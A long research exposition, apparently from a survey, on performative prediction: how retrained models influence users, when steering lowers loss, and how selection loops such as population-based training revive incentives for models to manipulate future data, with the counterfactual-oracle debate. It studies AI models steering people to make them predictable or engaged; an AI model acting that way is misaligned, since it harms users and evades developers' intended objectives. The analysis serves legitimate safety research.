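Retraining on the latest data always returns (0, 0), because the mean minimises squared error and both numbers have mean zero whether or not the previous version removed the variance of y₁. If a developer started with the steering model, one round of retraining would undo the steering, and the loss would rise from 1.25 to 2 in the next round. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to steer is present whenever σ² exceeds 0.25, but plain retraining keeps it hidden.

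This problem also shows that restoring the steering term may not be enough to make a model steer. Near (0, 0), a slightly higher prediction for y₂ leaves the variance of y₁ unchanged, so the steering term is zero there. A model trained with small steps along the full gradient of performative risk would therefore stay at (0, 0). Discovering the gain requires comparing models on both sides of the threshold. An outer loop can do that, and adding one made some learners fail this test.

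### How far the stable model can be from the best one

If people respond only weakly, steering can't achieve much, and the two solutions should be close. Perdomo and colleagues proved a bound on the distance between any stable point θ_PS and any optimal point θ_PO:

distance between θ_PS and θ_PO ≤ 2L_zε/γ

Here ε is the sensitivity and γ the strong convexity of the loss, as in the convergence theorem. The new constant L_z limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The argument takes three steps, with r for the distance between the two models:

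1. The stable model has the lowest loss on its own data. Strong convexity means that the optimal model, at a distance r, has a loss on those data that is at least γr²/2 higher.
2. On its own data, the optimal model does at least as well as the stable model does on its own. Moving from the stable model's data to its own must therefore lower the optimal model's loss by at least γr²/2.
3. The two sets of data differ by at most εr, so the move can't change the loss by more than L_zεr. Hence γr²/2 is at most L_zεr, and dividing by γr/2 gives the bound.

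Kehrenberg and colleagues also report a version of the bound for users who carry habits over from earlier deployments. This version divides the original bound by 1 − ε, so a sensitivity (ε) of 0.5 doubles the permitted distance.

The bound is often too loose to be useful. With the loss ½(z − θ)², moving a data point changes the loss more when the point is further from the model's output. If users want between 0 and 20 sentences and the chatbot can add between 0 and 20, L_z is 20. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 1, the bound allows a distance of up to 20 sentences, which is the largest distance possible.

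Miller and colleagues proved that the stable point can even be the worst model available. In their example, the data point z is always εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

To give the symbols a meaning, let θ be how strongly a chatbot promotes some habit and z how far users have taken it up, with negative values for discouraging the habit and for avoiding it. The company gains when promotion and uptake go together, and strong promotion in either direction has a cost. Substituting z = εθ gives the performative risk:

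PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ each time, so it converges to 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. But if ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket is negative, and θ = 0 has the highest performative risk. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model for every ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

Take β = γ = 1, ε = 0.8 and a first version with θ = 5, where θ can lie between −10 and 10:

| Version | θ | Loss on the previous version's data | Loss on its own data |
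|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – | −7.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −8 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 | −5.12 | −3.07 |
| 4 | 2.56 | −3.28 | −1.97 |

Before each release, the developer sees the new version beat the old one on the old one's data, but then sees it do worse once it has its own users. The lowest possible risk is −30, at the extremes of 10 and −10.

In this reading of the example, the "worst" model is the one that doesn't influence users at all. It is worst by the company's own measure, but whether it is bad for the users depends on the habit.

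The formula also shows why the optimum can be hard to find. Above γ/(2β), the performative risk in this example curves downwards even though the loss curves upwards. Miller and colleagues proved that the performative risk is convex below this threshold if the data also satisfy mixture dominance, which means that blending the parameters of two models never produces data with a higher average loss than a blend of the two models' data. They also found families of responses for which the performative risk is convex however strongly people react. When the performative risk is convex, a method that keeps moving downhill can reach the optimum.

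### Methods that seek the optimum

Developers who want the lowest performative risk have to find out how people would respond to models they haven't deployed. Researchers have proposed three main ways to do this.

Derivative-free methods measure the response by trial. The developer deploys slightly altered versions of the current model, compares their losses after people have reacted, and moves the parameters in the direction that did better. The developer does not need to calculate the steering term, or even know that users are changing, because the measured losses already include the effect of any change. Hardt and colleagues therefore count randomised experiments and A/B tests, unlike training on historical data, as ways of seeking the optimum.

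These methods need a lot of data. With d parameters, they need a number of samples roughly proportional to d²/Δ² to get within Δ of the lowest risk, even when the performative risk is convex.

Bandit methods, which balance trying new options against using ones that have worked, don't need convexity. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes an algorithm that needs fewer deployments because it uses the data from each one to evaluate other models. Once model A is live, the developer can calculate the risk of any other model B on A's data. People might react differently to B, but its performative risk differs from that figure by at most L_zε times the distance between A and B. If B would be worse than some known alternative even in the best case, the developer can rule it out without deploying it.

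The number of deployments needed still grows quickly with d, the number of dimensions the algorithm has to search. Over T deployments, the total excess risk over the optimum can grow like T^((d+1)/(d+2)). With ten dimensions the exponent is 11/12, so halving the average excess takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. Searching all the parameters of a language model this way is infeasible, though a developer might search over a few settings, such as the length or warmth of its answers.

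Plug-in methods build a model of people's reactions and optimise against it. Miller and colleagues studied a version with two stages:

1. The developer deploys randomly chosen models and records the data that each produces. A regression on these records estimates how the data shift with the parameters.
2. The developer simulates the data that any candidate would produce and picks the candidate with the lowest simulated risk.

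If people's data shift in proportion to the parameters, and there are about as many parameters as measurements per person, this method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ instead of d²/Δ². Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a related method, PerfGD, which estimates how the whole density of the data depends on the model and uses that estimate to put the steering term back into gradient descent. Both methods require the developer to choose a general form for people's reactions, and if that form is wrong, some error remains however much data the developer collects.

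Miller and colleagues compared these approaches with retraining on the simulated bank from the previous section. With a sensitivity of 0.0001, both the derivative-free and the plug-in method found noticeably more accurate classifiers than retraining. The plug-in method needed a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. With a sensitivity of 100, far beyond what the theory covers, the plug-in method lost only a little accuracy, but the derivative-free method failed despite extensive tuning. The test favoured the plug-in method because the simulated applicants shifted their features in exactly the way it assumed. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that real-world experiments in this field are rare, partly because people can take years to respond to a model.

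A company that measures a low performative risk on its current users could still be badly wrong about new ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which an app's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite.

### Why the optimum is not a recommendation

Much of this literature treats the stable point as second best to the optimum. Miller and colleagues call the stable point an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict the model, and Kehrenberg and colleagues say that a developer usually wants the optimum. This ranking makes sense if the only aim is a low loss, but a model can lower its loss by making people more predictable, which may not help them and may even harm them.

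An example from Perdomo and colleagues makes this concrete. They describe a coin whose bias moves towards whatever the model predicts, and we can read the coin as an exam. Half of the students are well prepared and would pass with a probability of 70% if the model predicted 50% for everyone. The other half would pass with a probability of 30%. Students hear their prediction, and every percentage point above or below 50% moves their actual chance by 0.2 points in the same direction. With squared error as the loss, the formulas in the paper give these results:

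| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for well-prepared students | 75% | 83% |
| Share of them who pass | 75% | 77% |
| Prediction for poorly prepared students | 25% | 17% |
| Share of them who pass | 25% | 23% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The stable model gives every student an accurate prediction. The optimal model predicts too high a pass rate for the well-prepared students and too low a pass rate for the poorly prepared ones. Its loss is still lower, because the exaggerated predictions make the results more certain. They also lower the pass rate of the poorly prepared students.

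Miller and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the outcome is random and its average equals whatever the model predicts. Every model is stable, because the average outcome already matches the prediction and retraining changes nothing. The optimal model predicts zero, which makes the outcome zero. If the outcome were the time people spend reading, the model with the lowest performative risk would stop them from reading altogether.

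The same problem arises when companies have objectives other than accuracy. Hardt and colleagues mention a platform that recommends addictive content to increase engagement. How much a company can gain from such steering depends on its performative power, P. They define this as the largest average change in people's data that the company could cause by any action open to it. They prove that a model trained on past data has a performative risk at most 4L_zP above the optimum. A company with little power over its users therefore has little to gain from steering them, while one with a lot of power may have much to gain, although the bound doesn't guarantee it.

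Steering can also help people, and then it is a disadvantage that plain retraining doesn't account for it. A lender might want a model that predicts defaults accurately and also keeps them rare. Miller and colleagues consider adding a penalty to the loss that depends only on the data, such as one for a high default rate. The penalty doesn't move the stable points, because retraining holds the data fixed, which makes the penalty the same for every candidate model. It would affect only a method that seeks the optimum.

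Such a penalty would let a developer discourage harmful changes in users, but the developer would have to specify and measure those changes. That is feasible for loan defaults but much harder for a chatbot's effect on what its users believe or want. Any harmful change that the penalty missed would still count in the model's favour if it lowered the loss. When the data are people's own judgements, dropping the steering term is a useful protection, which a developer loses by replacing retraining with a search for the optimum.

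## How plain retraining changes users without being rewarded for it

Plain retraining leaves out the steering term, but users can still change a great deal under it because each version learns from people the previous version has already influenced.

### A model of watch time

Moritz Hardt analyses this process in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In the main example, a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video, and displays the videos with the highest predictions more prominently. Prominence makes people watch for longer, so a prediction partly brings about what it predicts. If the platform predicts a watch time of f for a video, people watch it on average for

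αf* + βf

The stable signal f*, such as the video's quality, doesn't depend on the model, and α is its strength. The feedback coefficient β measures the model's influence, so with β = 0.5, every extra minute of predicted watch time adds half a minute of actual watch time.

After each deployment, the platform picks the prediction a that minimises the squared error plus a penalty δa² on large predictions. If people now watch for m minutes on average, it has to minimise (a − m)² + δa². The minimum is at a = m/(1 + δ), so retraining gives

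fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

If β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, the predictions converge to αf*/(1 + δ − β). The table shows a video with a stable signal of one minute, with α = 1 and a first version that predicts zero:

| Feedback β | Penalty δ | Next three predictions | Final prediction | Final watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1, 1.9, 2.71 | 10 | 10 |
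| 1.2 | 0 | 1, 2.2, 3.64 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.67, 1.2, 1.63 | 3.33 | 5 |

With β = 0.9, people end up watching ten times as long as they would if the platform predicted zero. At β = 1, each round adds another minute, so watch time never stabilizes. The penalty in the last row stops the runaway growth, but people still watch five times as long as they would with a prediction of zero, and the predictions are now a third too low.

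The same formula applies to yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks if f* and f are log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of clicks to non-clicks). Suppose 55% of people would click on an item if the model predicted log-odds of zero. With β = 0.9, retraining multiplies the log-odds by ten, and 88% end up clicking.

Hardt draws an optimistic conclusion from the model. If β is the same for every video, retraining multiplies all the watch times by the same factor, so the videos keep the order that f* gives them. A platform that needs only the order can also rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. The predictions then converge to the right proportions however strong the positive feedback is, though strong feedback slows convergence. If a click depends 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on quality, predictions that start unrelated to quality agree closely with it within 24 rounds.

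The order can change if feedback differs between videos, a case the paper also covers. Suppose a good video has a stable signal of two minutes and a β of 0.5, while a worse one has a signal of one minute and a β of 0.9. Without a penalty, the good video settles at 4 minutes and the worse one at 10, because the worse video's audience responds more strongly to promotion. A penalty of 0.5 restores the order in this example, with predictions of 2 and 1.67. The stable signal f* can also include things other than quality, such as a lasting taste for flattery that no model created, and retraining will amplify those too.

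### Why the drift brings no gain

Drift on this scale might look like the work of a process that benefits from it. In this model it isn't, as we can check by calculating the performative risk. Let v be the variance of watch times around their average, and suppose the model can't change it. With no penalty, the expected squared error for a video is

(f − αf* − βf)² + v = ((1 − β)f − αf*)² + v

The square can't be negative, and it is zero when f = αf*/(1 − β), which is also the stable point. The stable model therefore has the lowest performative risk, and that risk is v for any β. A platform whose visitors watch for ten times as long has the same loss as one with no influence. This remains true if the model changes which videos people look at, as long as v is the same for every video.

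When β is 1.2, the drift even makes the loss worse. When a version predicts 1 minute, users watch for 2.2 minutes, an error of 1.2. The next version predicts 2.2 minutes and is wrong by 1.44, and the error keeps growing by 20% per version. If predictions can't be negative, performative risk is lowest when the model predicts zero, where the error is 1 minute, and retraining moves predictions away from that point. The platform may well earn more from the extra watching, but the training loss doesn't include those earnings.

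A gap between the stable and the optimal model opens only when deployment can change something besides the average, such as how predictable people are. The earlier chatbot whose longer explanations divided its users was a case of this. Kabra and Patel calculate the size of the gap for squared error. If a one-unit change in the model's parameter moves the average of the data by μ and their standard deviation by s, the stable model's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by a fraction

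s² / (1 − μ)²

In the chatbot example, μ and s were both 0.5, so the fraction was 1 and the stable model had twice the lowest possible loss. When μ is 0.9, an s of only 0.1 is enough to double the loss. If a model strongly influences what people want on average, even a slight influence over how much they differ creates a large incentive to steer them.

Kabra and Patel also proved that a penalty of the right size brings retraining to the optimal point in such cases. The penalty has the same form as δ in the watch-time model. In the chatbot example, a penalty of 0.5 makes retraining set θ to (1 + 0.5θ)/1.5, which settles at the optimal value of one sentence instead of two. A penalty that a developer adds to keep retraining stable can therefore have the same result as restoring the steering term. To choose the right penalty on purpose, the developer would need to know how the spread responds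 to the model. The developer could also find it by trying several penalties on live users and keeping the one with the lowest loss, but that would be running an outer loop.

### Greedy retraining when interests are aligned

In the watch-time model, people respond to predictions by a fixed formula, but chatbot users also learn how to phrase their requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which users changed their prompts to get better results, and others in which users became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes.

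Banihashem, Collina and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, study retraining with users who adapt strategically. Their simplified model also assumes that prompts don't fully reveal what users want, and that developers retrain greedily, always using whatever looks best on the data so far and never trying an alternative just to learn about it. They focus on the favourable case in which the AI and the users have the same interests.

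Even then, they found that the system can fail in two ways. It may explore too little and settle on an outcome worse than the best equilibrium, which has a positive probability in every problem they consider. In some problems it can also end up strictly worse off than it started, and the problems where this happens don't depend on an exact coincidence of numbers.

Users and a developer can get stuck even when they want the same thing. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, and the chatbot can't tell them apart unless those who want detail add the words "in detail". The current version ignores those words and gives everyone a short answer, so users have no reason to add them. As long as nobody adds them, the developer has no data from which the next version could learn what they mean. Users and the developer would both prefer that users add the words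 and the chatbot follow them, but neither can bring this about alone.

Deterioration is harder to explain when users and developer have the same interests. If they took turns, and each made the choice that was truly best given what the other was doing, the result could never get worse, because neither would make a change that lowered their shared payoff. So deterioration requires someone to act on wrong or outdated information. Suppose the first version did follow the words "in detail" four times out of five, which satisfied 92% of users overall. If the users' first few attempts happened to fail, they might conclude that the words don't work and stop adding them. Satisfaction would fall to 60%, and greedy retraining would not bring the words back into use.

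*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that greedy learning in a bandit problem escapes such traps and succeeds in the long run exactly when learning the true average reward of an inferior option would be enough to reveal that it is inferior. If the developer in the example knew that the best possible chatbot satisfies at least 90% of users, a satisfaction rate of 60% would show that a better chatbot exists. Without that knowledge, 60% could be the best possible rate. The paper adds that any reasonable algorithm would also succeed in the cases where greedy learning does, so greedy learning succeeds only on easy problems.

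In the invented example, the users changed their behaviour, which lowered the developer's ratings. A process that rewarded influence on users might have done better, because it could have favoured a chatbot that told people about the words "in detail".

### Users who carry the effects of earlier versions

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop the assumption that people respond only to the version that is live now. They call their framework stateful, because the population's current condition affects how it responds to the next model. If d is the distribution of users' data before the developer deploys model θ, the distribution afterwards is

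d′ = Tr(d; θ)

where Tr is a fixed transition rule that the developer doesn't know. The original theory is the special case in which d makes no difference.

Stability now requires that the users no longer change while the model stays deployed, so that Tr(d; θ) = d, and that the model has the lowest loss on their data. Brown and colleagues call such a combination of users and model a stable pair. A model that fits today's users perfectly isn't stable if those users are still adapting to it.

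Memory can simply slow things down. In one of their examples, a fraction r of the population responds to the new version in each round and everyone else stays as they were:

Tr(d; θ) = (1 − r)d + rD(θ)

If the developer left one model in place, users would eventually reach D(θ), the same distribution as without memory. Retraining therefore still converges to two sentences in the earlier example, where users wanted 1 + 0.5θ sentences of explanation. But with r = 0.2, the remaining distance shrinks by only 10% per version, compared with 50% without memory.

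Other kinds of memory amplify the model's influence. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome in each round is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous round's outcome. With squared error, retraining sets θ to the latest outcome, so each new θ equals 1 plus 2ε times the previous one. When ε = 0.4, θ converges to 5, compared with 1.67 without the memory term εd. When ε = 0.6, θ diverges, but without the memory term it would converge to 2.5.

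Waiting for users to settle before each retraining doesn't help in the second case. Under a fixed model θ they would settle at 2.5 + 1.5θ, and θ would grow even faster from version to version. Brown and colleagues proved a general result that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is less than 1, where β and γ are again the smoothness and strong convexity of the loss. When β and γ are equal, the limit on ε is one half instead of one.

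They also simulated a bank whose applicants fell into three groups. One group adjusted to the current credit model, another to the model from one round earlier, and the third to the model from two rounds earlier. Except when applicants responded very strongly, the model became accurate long before it stopped changing. A developer who looked only at accuracy could conclude that the model and the applicants had settled while both were still changing.

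### When influence could pay several versions later

Persistence matters to the main question because a later version can benefit from a change in users only if the change lasts until that version is deployed. Under the rule with fraction r, suppose one version changes its users and all later versions would leave them alone. If r is 0.8, 20% of the change remains one version later and almost none after five. If r is 0.2, 80% remains after one version and 33% after five.

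In the test problem from Krueger and colleagues, predicting above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the loss in that round and removes the variance of the first number in the next. If the effect lasted n rounds instead, the model would need to steer only once every n rounds, which would add an average of 0.25/n to the loss per round. Steering would then reduce the long-run loss if the variance it removed was greater than 0.25/n, so an effect that lasts five rounds lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.05. A longer effect therefore creates the incentive in more cases, though plain retraining still keeps it hidden.

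The best strategy may then involve deploying more than one model. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss after its users have fully adapted to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this definition considers only developers who deploy a single model permanently, although the stateful problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. The state is the users' current distribution, an action is a deployment, and each deployment affects later states.

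In the test problem with a variance of 1 and an effect that lasts two rounds, a model that always steers has a loss of 1.25. A developer who alternated between a steering and a non-steering model would have an average loss of 1.125, because the non-steering model would benefit from the change in users without the extra loss from steering. Plain retraining doesn't search for schedules like this, but a reinforcement learning algorithm that chose which version to deploy and counted later losses could find them.

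Some later methods account for slow responses. Brown and colleagues mention work by Ray and colleagues on populations whose memory fades geometrically, and by Izzo, Zou and Ying on data that change gradually in response to the model. Both aim for the optimal point instead of the stable one, so their objectives include the model's effect on the data, which plain retraining ignores, over a longer period.

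An early version can also affect later models even if users remember nothing, because each version learns from people who were responding to the one before. In the watch-time model without a penalty, an arbitrary extra minute in the first version's predictions adds β minutes to the second version's, β² to the third's, and so on. With β = 0.9, about 35% of the extra minute remains after ten retrainings.

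It is uncertain how long such effects last in real users. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of large collections of chat logs, cites earlier findings that people form false ideas about what language models can do and that these ideas may persist. Brown and colleagues acknowledge there is no clear way to check whether a population follows a fixed transition rule, let alone how sensitive it is.

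### What an observer can infer from drift

If a chatbot's users change over several versions and approval rises, the cause could be that dissatisfied users left. This could happen even if the model hadn't changed and no individual had changed their mind. If 60% of users are satisfied at first and half of the dissatisfied users leave between surveys, approval rises from 60% to 75% and then to 86%. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies a stateful setting of this kind, in which the mix of groups in the population depends on how accurate the model is for each group.

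Individual users also seem to adapt to models. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) found systematic changes in how people rephrased their prompts to Midjourney, an image generator. One of the two explanations it considers is that users drift towards the model's preferences. A developer could treat the images users chose to enlarge as preference data, and train the next version on those images and the final prompts. If users had adapted to the model, the next version would favour the adapted prompts even more. Each step could result from ordinary fitting to the data, without any reward to the model for changing users.

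To find out whether a model is causing a change at all, an observer usually has to intervene. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, distinguish performative drift, which a model's predictions cause, from intrinsic drift, which has other causes. Standard drift detectors can't tell the two apart. Their own method replaces some of the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern:

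1. It divides the range of one feature into bands and assigns the bands alternating predictions, whatever the true answers are.
2. After a fixed number of cases it swaps the predictions, so that each band gets both kinds in turn.
3. It tests whether cases became more or less common in a band depending on whether the prediction there matched a chosen target.

In the simulations, longer periods between swaps made real effects easier to detect. When there was no performative drift, the method raised a false alarm in at most 20% of runs. It became less reliable when the usual model handled more of the cases. A company would also have to give some users arbitrary predictions, which may be acceptable for video recommendations but not for loans or medical advice.

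Even a reliable positive result would show only that the model influences people. On the watch-time platform with β = 0.9, a suitable experiment would find very strong influence, but the platform's loss is no lower than it would be without any. To show that the cycle favours influence, the observer would have to compare versions, or candidates for release, that differ in how much they change people, and find that the more influential ones are more likely to survive or be copied because of the changes they caused. A single sequence of versions, each trained on data from the one before, doesn't provide that comparison.

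## Selection among trained models rewards influence on later data

Suppose a company tries out two candidates for its next chatbot over two periods, each with its own group of users. Candidate A often tells its users that checking answers is hardly worth the trouble, and candidate B never does. With the approval rates from the earlier example, the results are:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
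| Candidate A, with the remark | 69% | 74% |
| Candidate B, without it | 70% | 70% |

By period 2, A's users have stopped checking. They approve of 74% of its answers with the remark and would approve of 75% without it.

Ordinary training and selection between the candidates now have opposite effects on the remark. Training on A's data from period 2 compares answers that the same users rated. Answers with the remark do slightly worse, so a gradient step makes the remark rarer. But A as a whole is four points ahead of B, and a company that keeps A for that reason also keeps the remark. The lead comes from the state of A's users, but the company treats it as a reason to keep A's parameters.

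An outer loop that compares trained models and keeps or copies the best can therefore bring back an incentive that myopic training hides. This happens only if the candidates have separate users. If A and B served the same people, both would benefit from the softened ratings and B would win by a point. The comparison also has to come late enough, because B is still ahead at the end of period 1.

### The debate about counterfactual oracles

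AI safety researchers argued about this in 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, in the comments on Wei Dai's (2019) *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The post describes a question-answering system that learns only from a random sample of its questions. People establish the correct answers to those questions without seeing the system's output, so the system can't make its own predictions come true. Commenters discussed whether training could still produce a system that tries to do well in later episodes, where an episode is one round of acting and being scored.

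A commenter called Ofer proposed a thought experiment in which a training algorithm leaves the model unchanged at the end of each episode if it achieved the episode's goal, and otherwise replaces all its parameters with random ones. Although the algorithm uses only the result of the current episode, in the long run we should expect it to arrive at a model that succeeds in every later episode, if such a model exists, because any other model eventually fails and is replaced.

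A hypothetical example shows how this favours influence. Nine times out of ten, random parameters give an ordinary model that succeeds in 90% of episodes and so lasts 10 episodes on average. One time in ten, they give a model that uses its first episode to make later ones easier. This model has an 80% chance of surviving the first episode and a 99% chance of surviving each later one, so it lasts 81 episodes on average. Over a long run, models of this second kind would be in place about 47% of the time, even though they arise less often and do worse at first.

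Wei Dai objected that gradient descent doesn't work like this, because the gradient for a single episode leads away from parameters that increase the current loss to reduce a later one. Ofer accepted this and withdrew the argument as it applied to common learning algorithms, but thought it still held for evolutionary algorithms, which keep or discard whole models.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested asking whether an algorithm is more likely to produce a model *because* the model has a given property. By this test, Ofer's algorithm clearly favours models that improve future episodes, since any model that lasts must do so. Christiano saw no obvious mechanism for this in normal reinforcement learning, and said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising the reward within each episode.

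Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raised the possibility that ordinary training could produce a far-sighted model anyway, because long-term goals may be simpler to represent. Wei Dai doubted that such a model would survive training. He thought it would probably have parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and gradient descent could keep adjusting them until the model looked no further than the current episode. Hubinger was less sure, because reinforcement learning usually has a discount factor within episodes and none between them, and a model might keep applying the within-episode factor past the end of an episode.

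If further gradient steps erase far-sighted behaviour, an outer loop has to restore it faster than they remove it. Researchers have tested the argument on population-based training, which was Hubinger's example of a method that rewards performance across episodes.

### Population-based training

Population-based training trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that gradient descent doesn't adjust itself. Each model in the population goes through the same cycle:

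1. Step: gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters, using its current hyperparameters.
2. Evaluate: the algorithm measures the model's performance.
3. Exploit: after enough steps, a model that is doing badly compared with the others discards its parameters and hyperparameters and takes over those of a better model.
4. Explore: the algorithm changes the copied hyperparameters, for instance at random, and training continues.

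Jaderberg and colleagues used the method to improve game-playing agents, machine translation and image generation, not to make models far-sighted. It generally gave better final results than standard tuning.

The performance measure in the second step doesn't have to match the loss that gradient descent minimises. In a toy example from the same paper, a model has two parameters, and its performance is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. Gradient descent can't use this formula, so it uses a substitute whose hyperparameters determine how much weight each parameter gets. Two separate runs start with both parameters at 0.9. Each run brings a different parameter to zero, leaves the other at 0.9, and ends with a performance of about 0.4. If the hyperparameters can change during training, a model can bring first one parameter and then the other towards zero, and its performance can approach 1.2.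 The outer loop can therefore push models towards a goal other than the one used in their gradient steps. With a chatbot, that goal might be the approval rate after users have had a month to change.

An outer loop that selects among models can also be myopic. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes population-based training as greedy and notes that this can hurt performance later in training. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training, and population-based training can produce worse networks than these schedules do. A behaviour that helps only after many comparisons has the same problem, because the algorithm may replace the models that have it before then.

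Krueger and colleagues used a simple version. After each interval of T ordinary training steps, the algorithm replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, then slightly changes every learner's hyperparameters. In their two basic tests, learners are ranked by their loss or reward on the last step of the interval. They point out that the outer loop has unusual control because it copies the parameters themselves, many times in one training run.

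The first experiment used a prediction problem with two numbers. Making a prediction for one number that increased the current loss made the other number predictable a round later. Learners trained with gradient descent alone almost never learned to make that prediction, but with population-based training and a large population, they often did.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate. Krueger and colleagues replaced the second player with the agent's own previous action. The agent's reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did in the round before:

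| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Each time an agent cooperates, it gets half a point less in that round and a full point more in the next. A learner with discount factor γ should therefore cooperate if γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round in the long run, and one that always defects gets −0.5.

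The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agents should learn to defect. Each agent had a single parameter, which determined its probability of defecting, and couldn't observe its previous action. The inner loop applied REINFORCE only to the immediate reward.

Without an outer loop, the agents learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training with 10, 100 or 1,000 agents and intervals of different lengths, leaving the reward table, the inner loop and its discount factor unchanged. Cooperation became more common as the population grew and the interval shrank, but it emerged only when the population was large enough and the interval was short enough.

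Large populations help because they are more likely to contain an agent that happens to cooperate a lot and does unusually well as a result. The outer loop then copies that agent. Short intervals let the outer loop act more often and give the inner loop less time to undo the result. Suppose each inner step lowers the average probability of cooperating by one percentage point, and each round of copying raises it by five. With an interval of 3 inner steps, the probability rises by two points per cycle. With an interval of 10, it falls by five. So Wei Dai was right that gradient steps work against far-sighted behaviour, but when selection is frequent, they may not remove it fast enough.

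This limits the kind of influence that selection can favour. A longer interval before models are compared gives slow effects on users time to show up, but also gives gradient descent more time to remove the behaviour that caused them. The behaviour is most likely to be selected if its benefits appear quickly or if it reduces immediate reward so little that gradient descent hardly acts against it.

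### A control without copying

Any of several unusual features of population-based training might have caused the cooperation. To check, Krueger and colleagues also used REINFORCE as the outer loop. This outer loop adjusted the agents' parameters instead of copying agents. It optimized the total reward over the last T rounds, while the inner loop still optimized only the current round's reward.

The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when T was greater than 1. The reward table suggests why. Over T rounds, an agent that always cooperates pays half a point T times. It receives the extra point T − 1 times, because the benefit of its last action falls outside the window. Compared with an agent that always defects from the same starting point, its total is higher by

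(T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1

The cooperating agent is behind by 0.5 points when the window T is one round, level when T is two, and ahead for longer windows. When T is ten, it is ahead by four points.

The control shows that adding up rewards over a longer period is enough to bring the incentive back, even without copying or competition between agents. Population-based training also produced some cooperation with an interval of 1, when the comparison covers a single round, so a longer period isn't the only way. Krueger and colleagues attribute the cooperation at that interval to a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions.

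Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes the "intuitive episode", the unit developers choose to call an episode, such as one game or one conversation, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training penalises a model for failing to optimise. In the control, the intuitive episode is one round in every condition, but the outer loop extends the incentivized episode to T rounds.

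The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training process. If training runs from January to the end of June, consequences that arrive after June can't have affected the model. Deployment-retraining cycles have no fixed end, so if a company keeps selecting among descendants of the same model, this limit keeps growing. The company may still think of each answer as a separate episode, because it rewards each one separately.

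### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulation closer to a real product. A recommender shows news articles of 10 types to users of 10 types. Each user type has a level of loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and a set of interests, which determines what they click on. Each step goes as follows:

1. A user arrives. Types with higher loyalty are more likely to be drawn.
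2. The recommender predicts which type of article the user will click on and puts an article of a type drawn from its predictions at the top.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
4. The loyalty of this user type changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article. If the type dislikes the article, its loyalty falls.
5. The type's interest in the top article rises by 0.003, and the simulation then rescales its interests so that their overall size stays the same.

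The recommender can become more accurate by learning what users like, but also by changing which users visit or what they like. How often a type of user visits grows exponentially with its loyalty, so a type with one more point of loyalty than another visits about 2.7 times as often. A type shown only articles it liked as much as the simulation allows would gain that point in 34 visits. After a few hundred steps, a single type usually made up almost the whole audience, and the recommender then had only one set of interests to predict.

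Each recommender was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained by gradient descent to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own initially identical copy of the simulated users. The recommenders trained in both conditions, but in one of them an outer loop also compared their accuracy every 10 steps and copied the best over the worst, without changing the hyperparameters. The researchers ran 20 trials, using the same random seeds in both conditions.

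With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The rules of the simulation guarantee some drift, and it occurred without selection too.

More accurate recommenders might change their users more even if they weren't selected for it, because reliably putting a user's favourite topic at the top raises loyalty and strengthens that interest. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders with and without selection at equal accuracy. Those under selection changed their users less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive that selection reveals.

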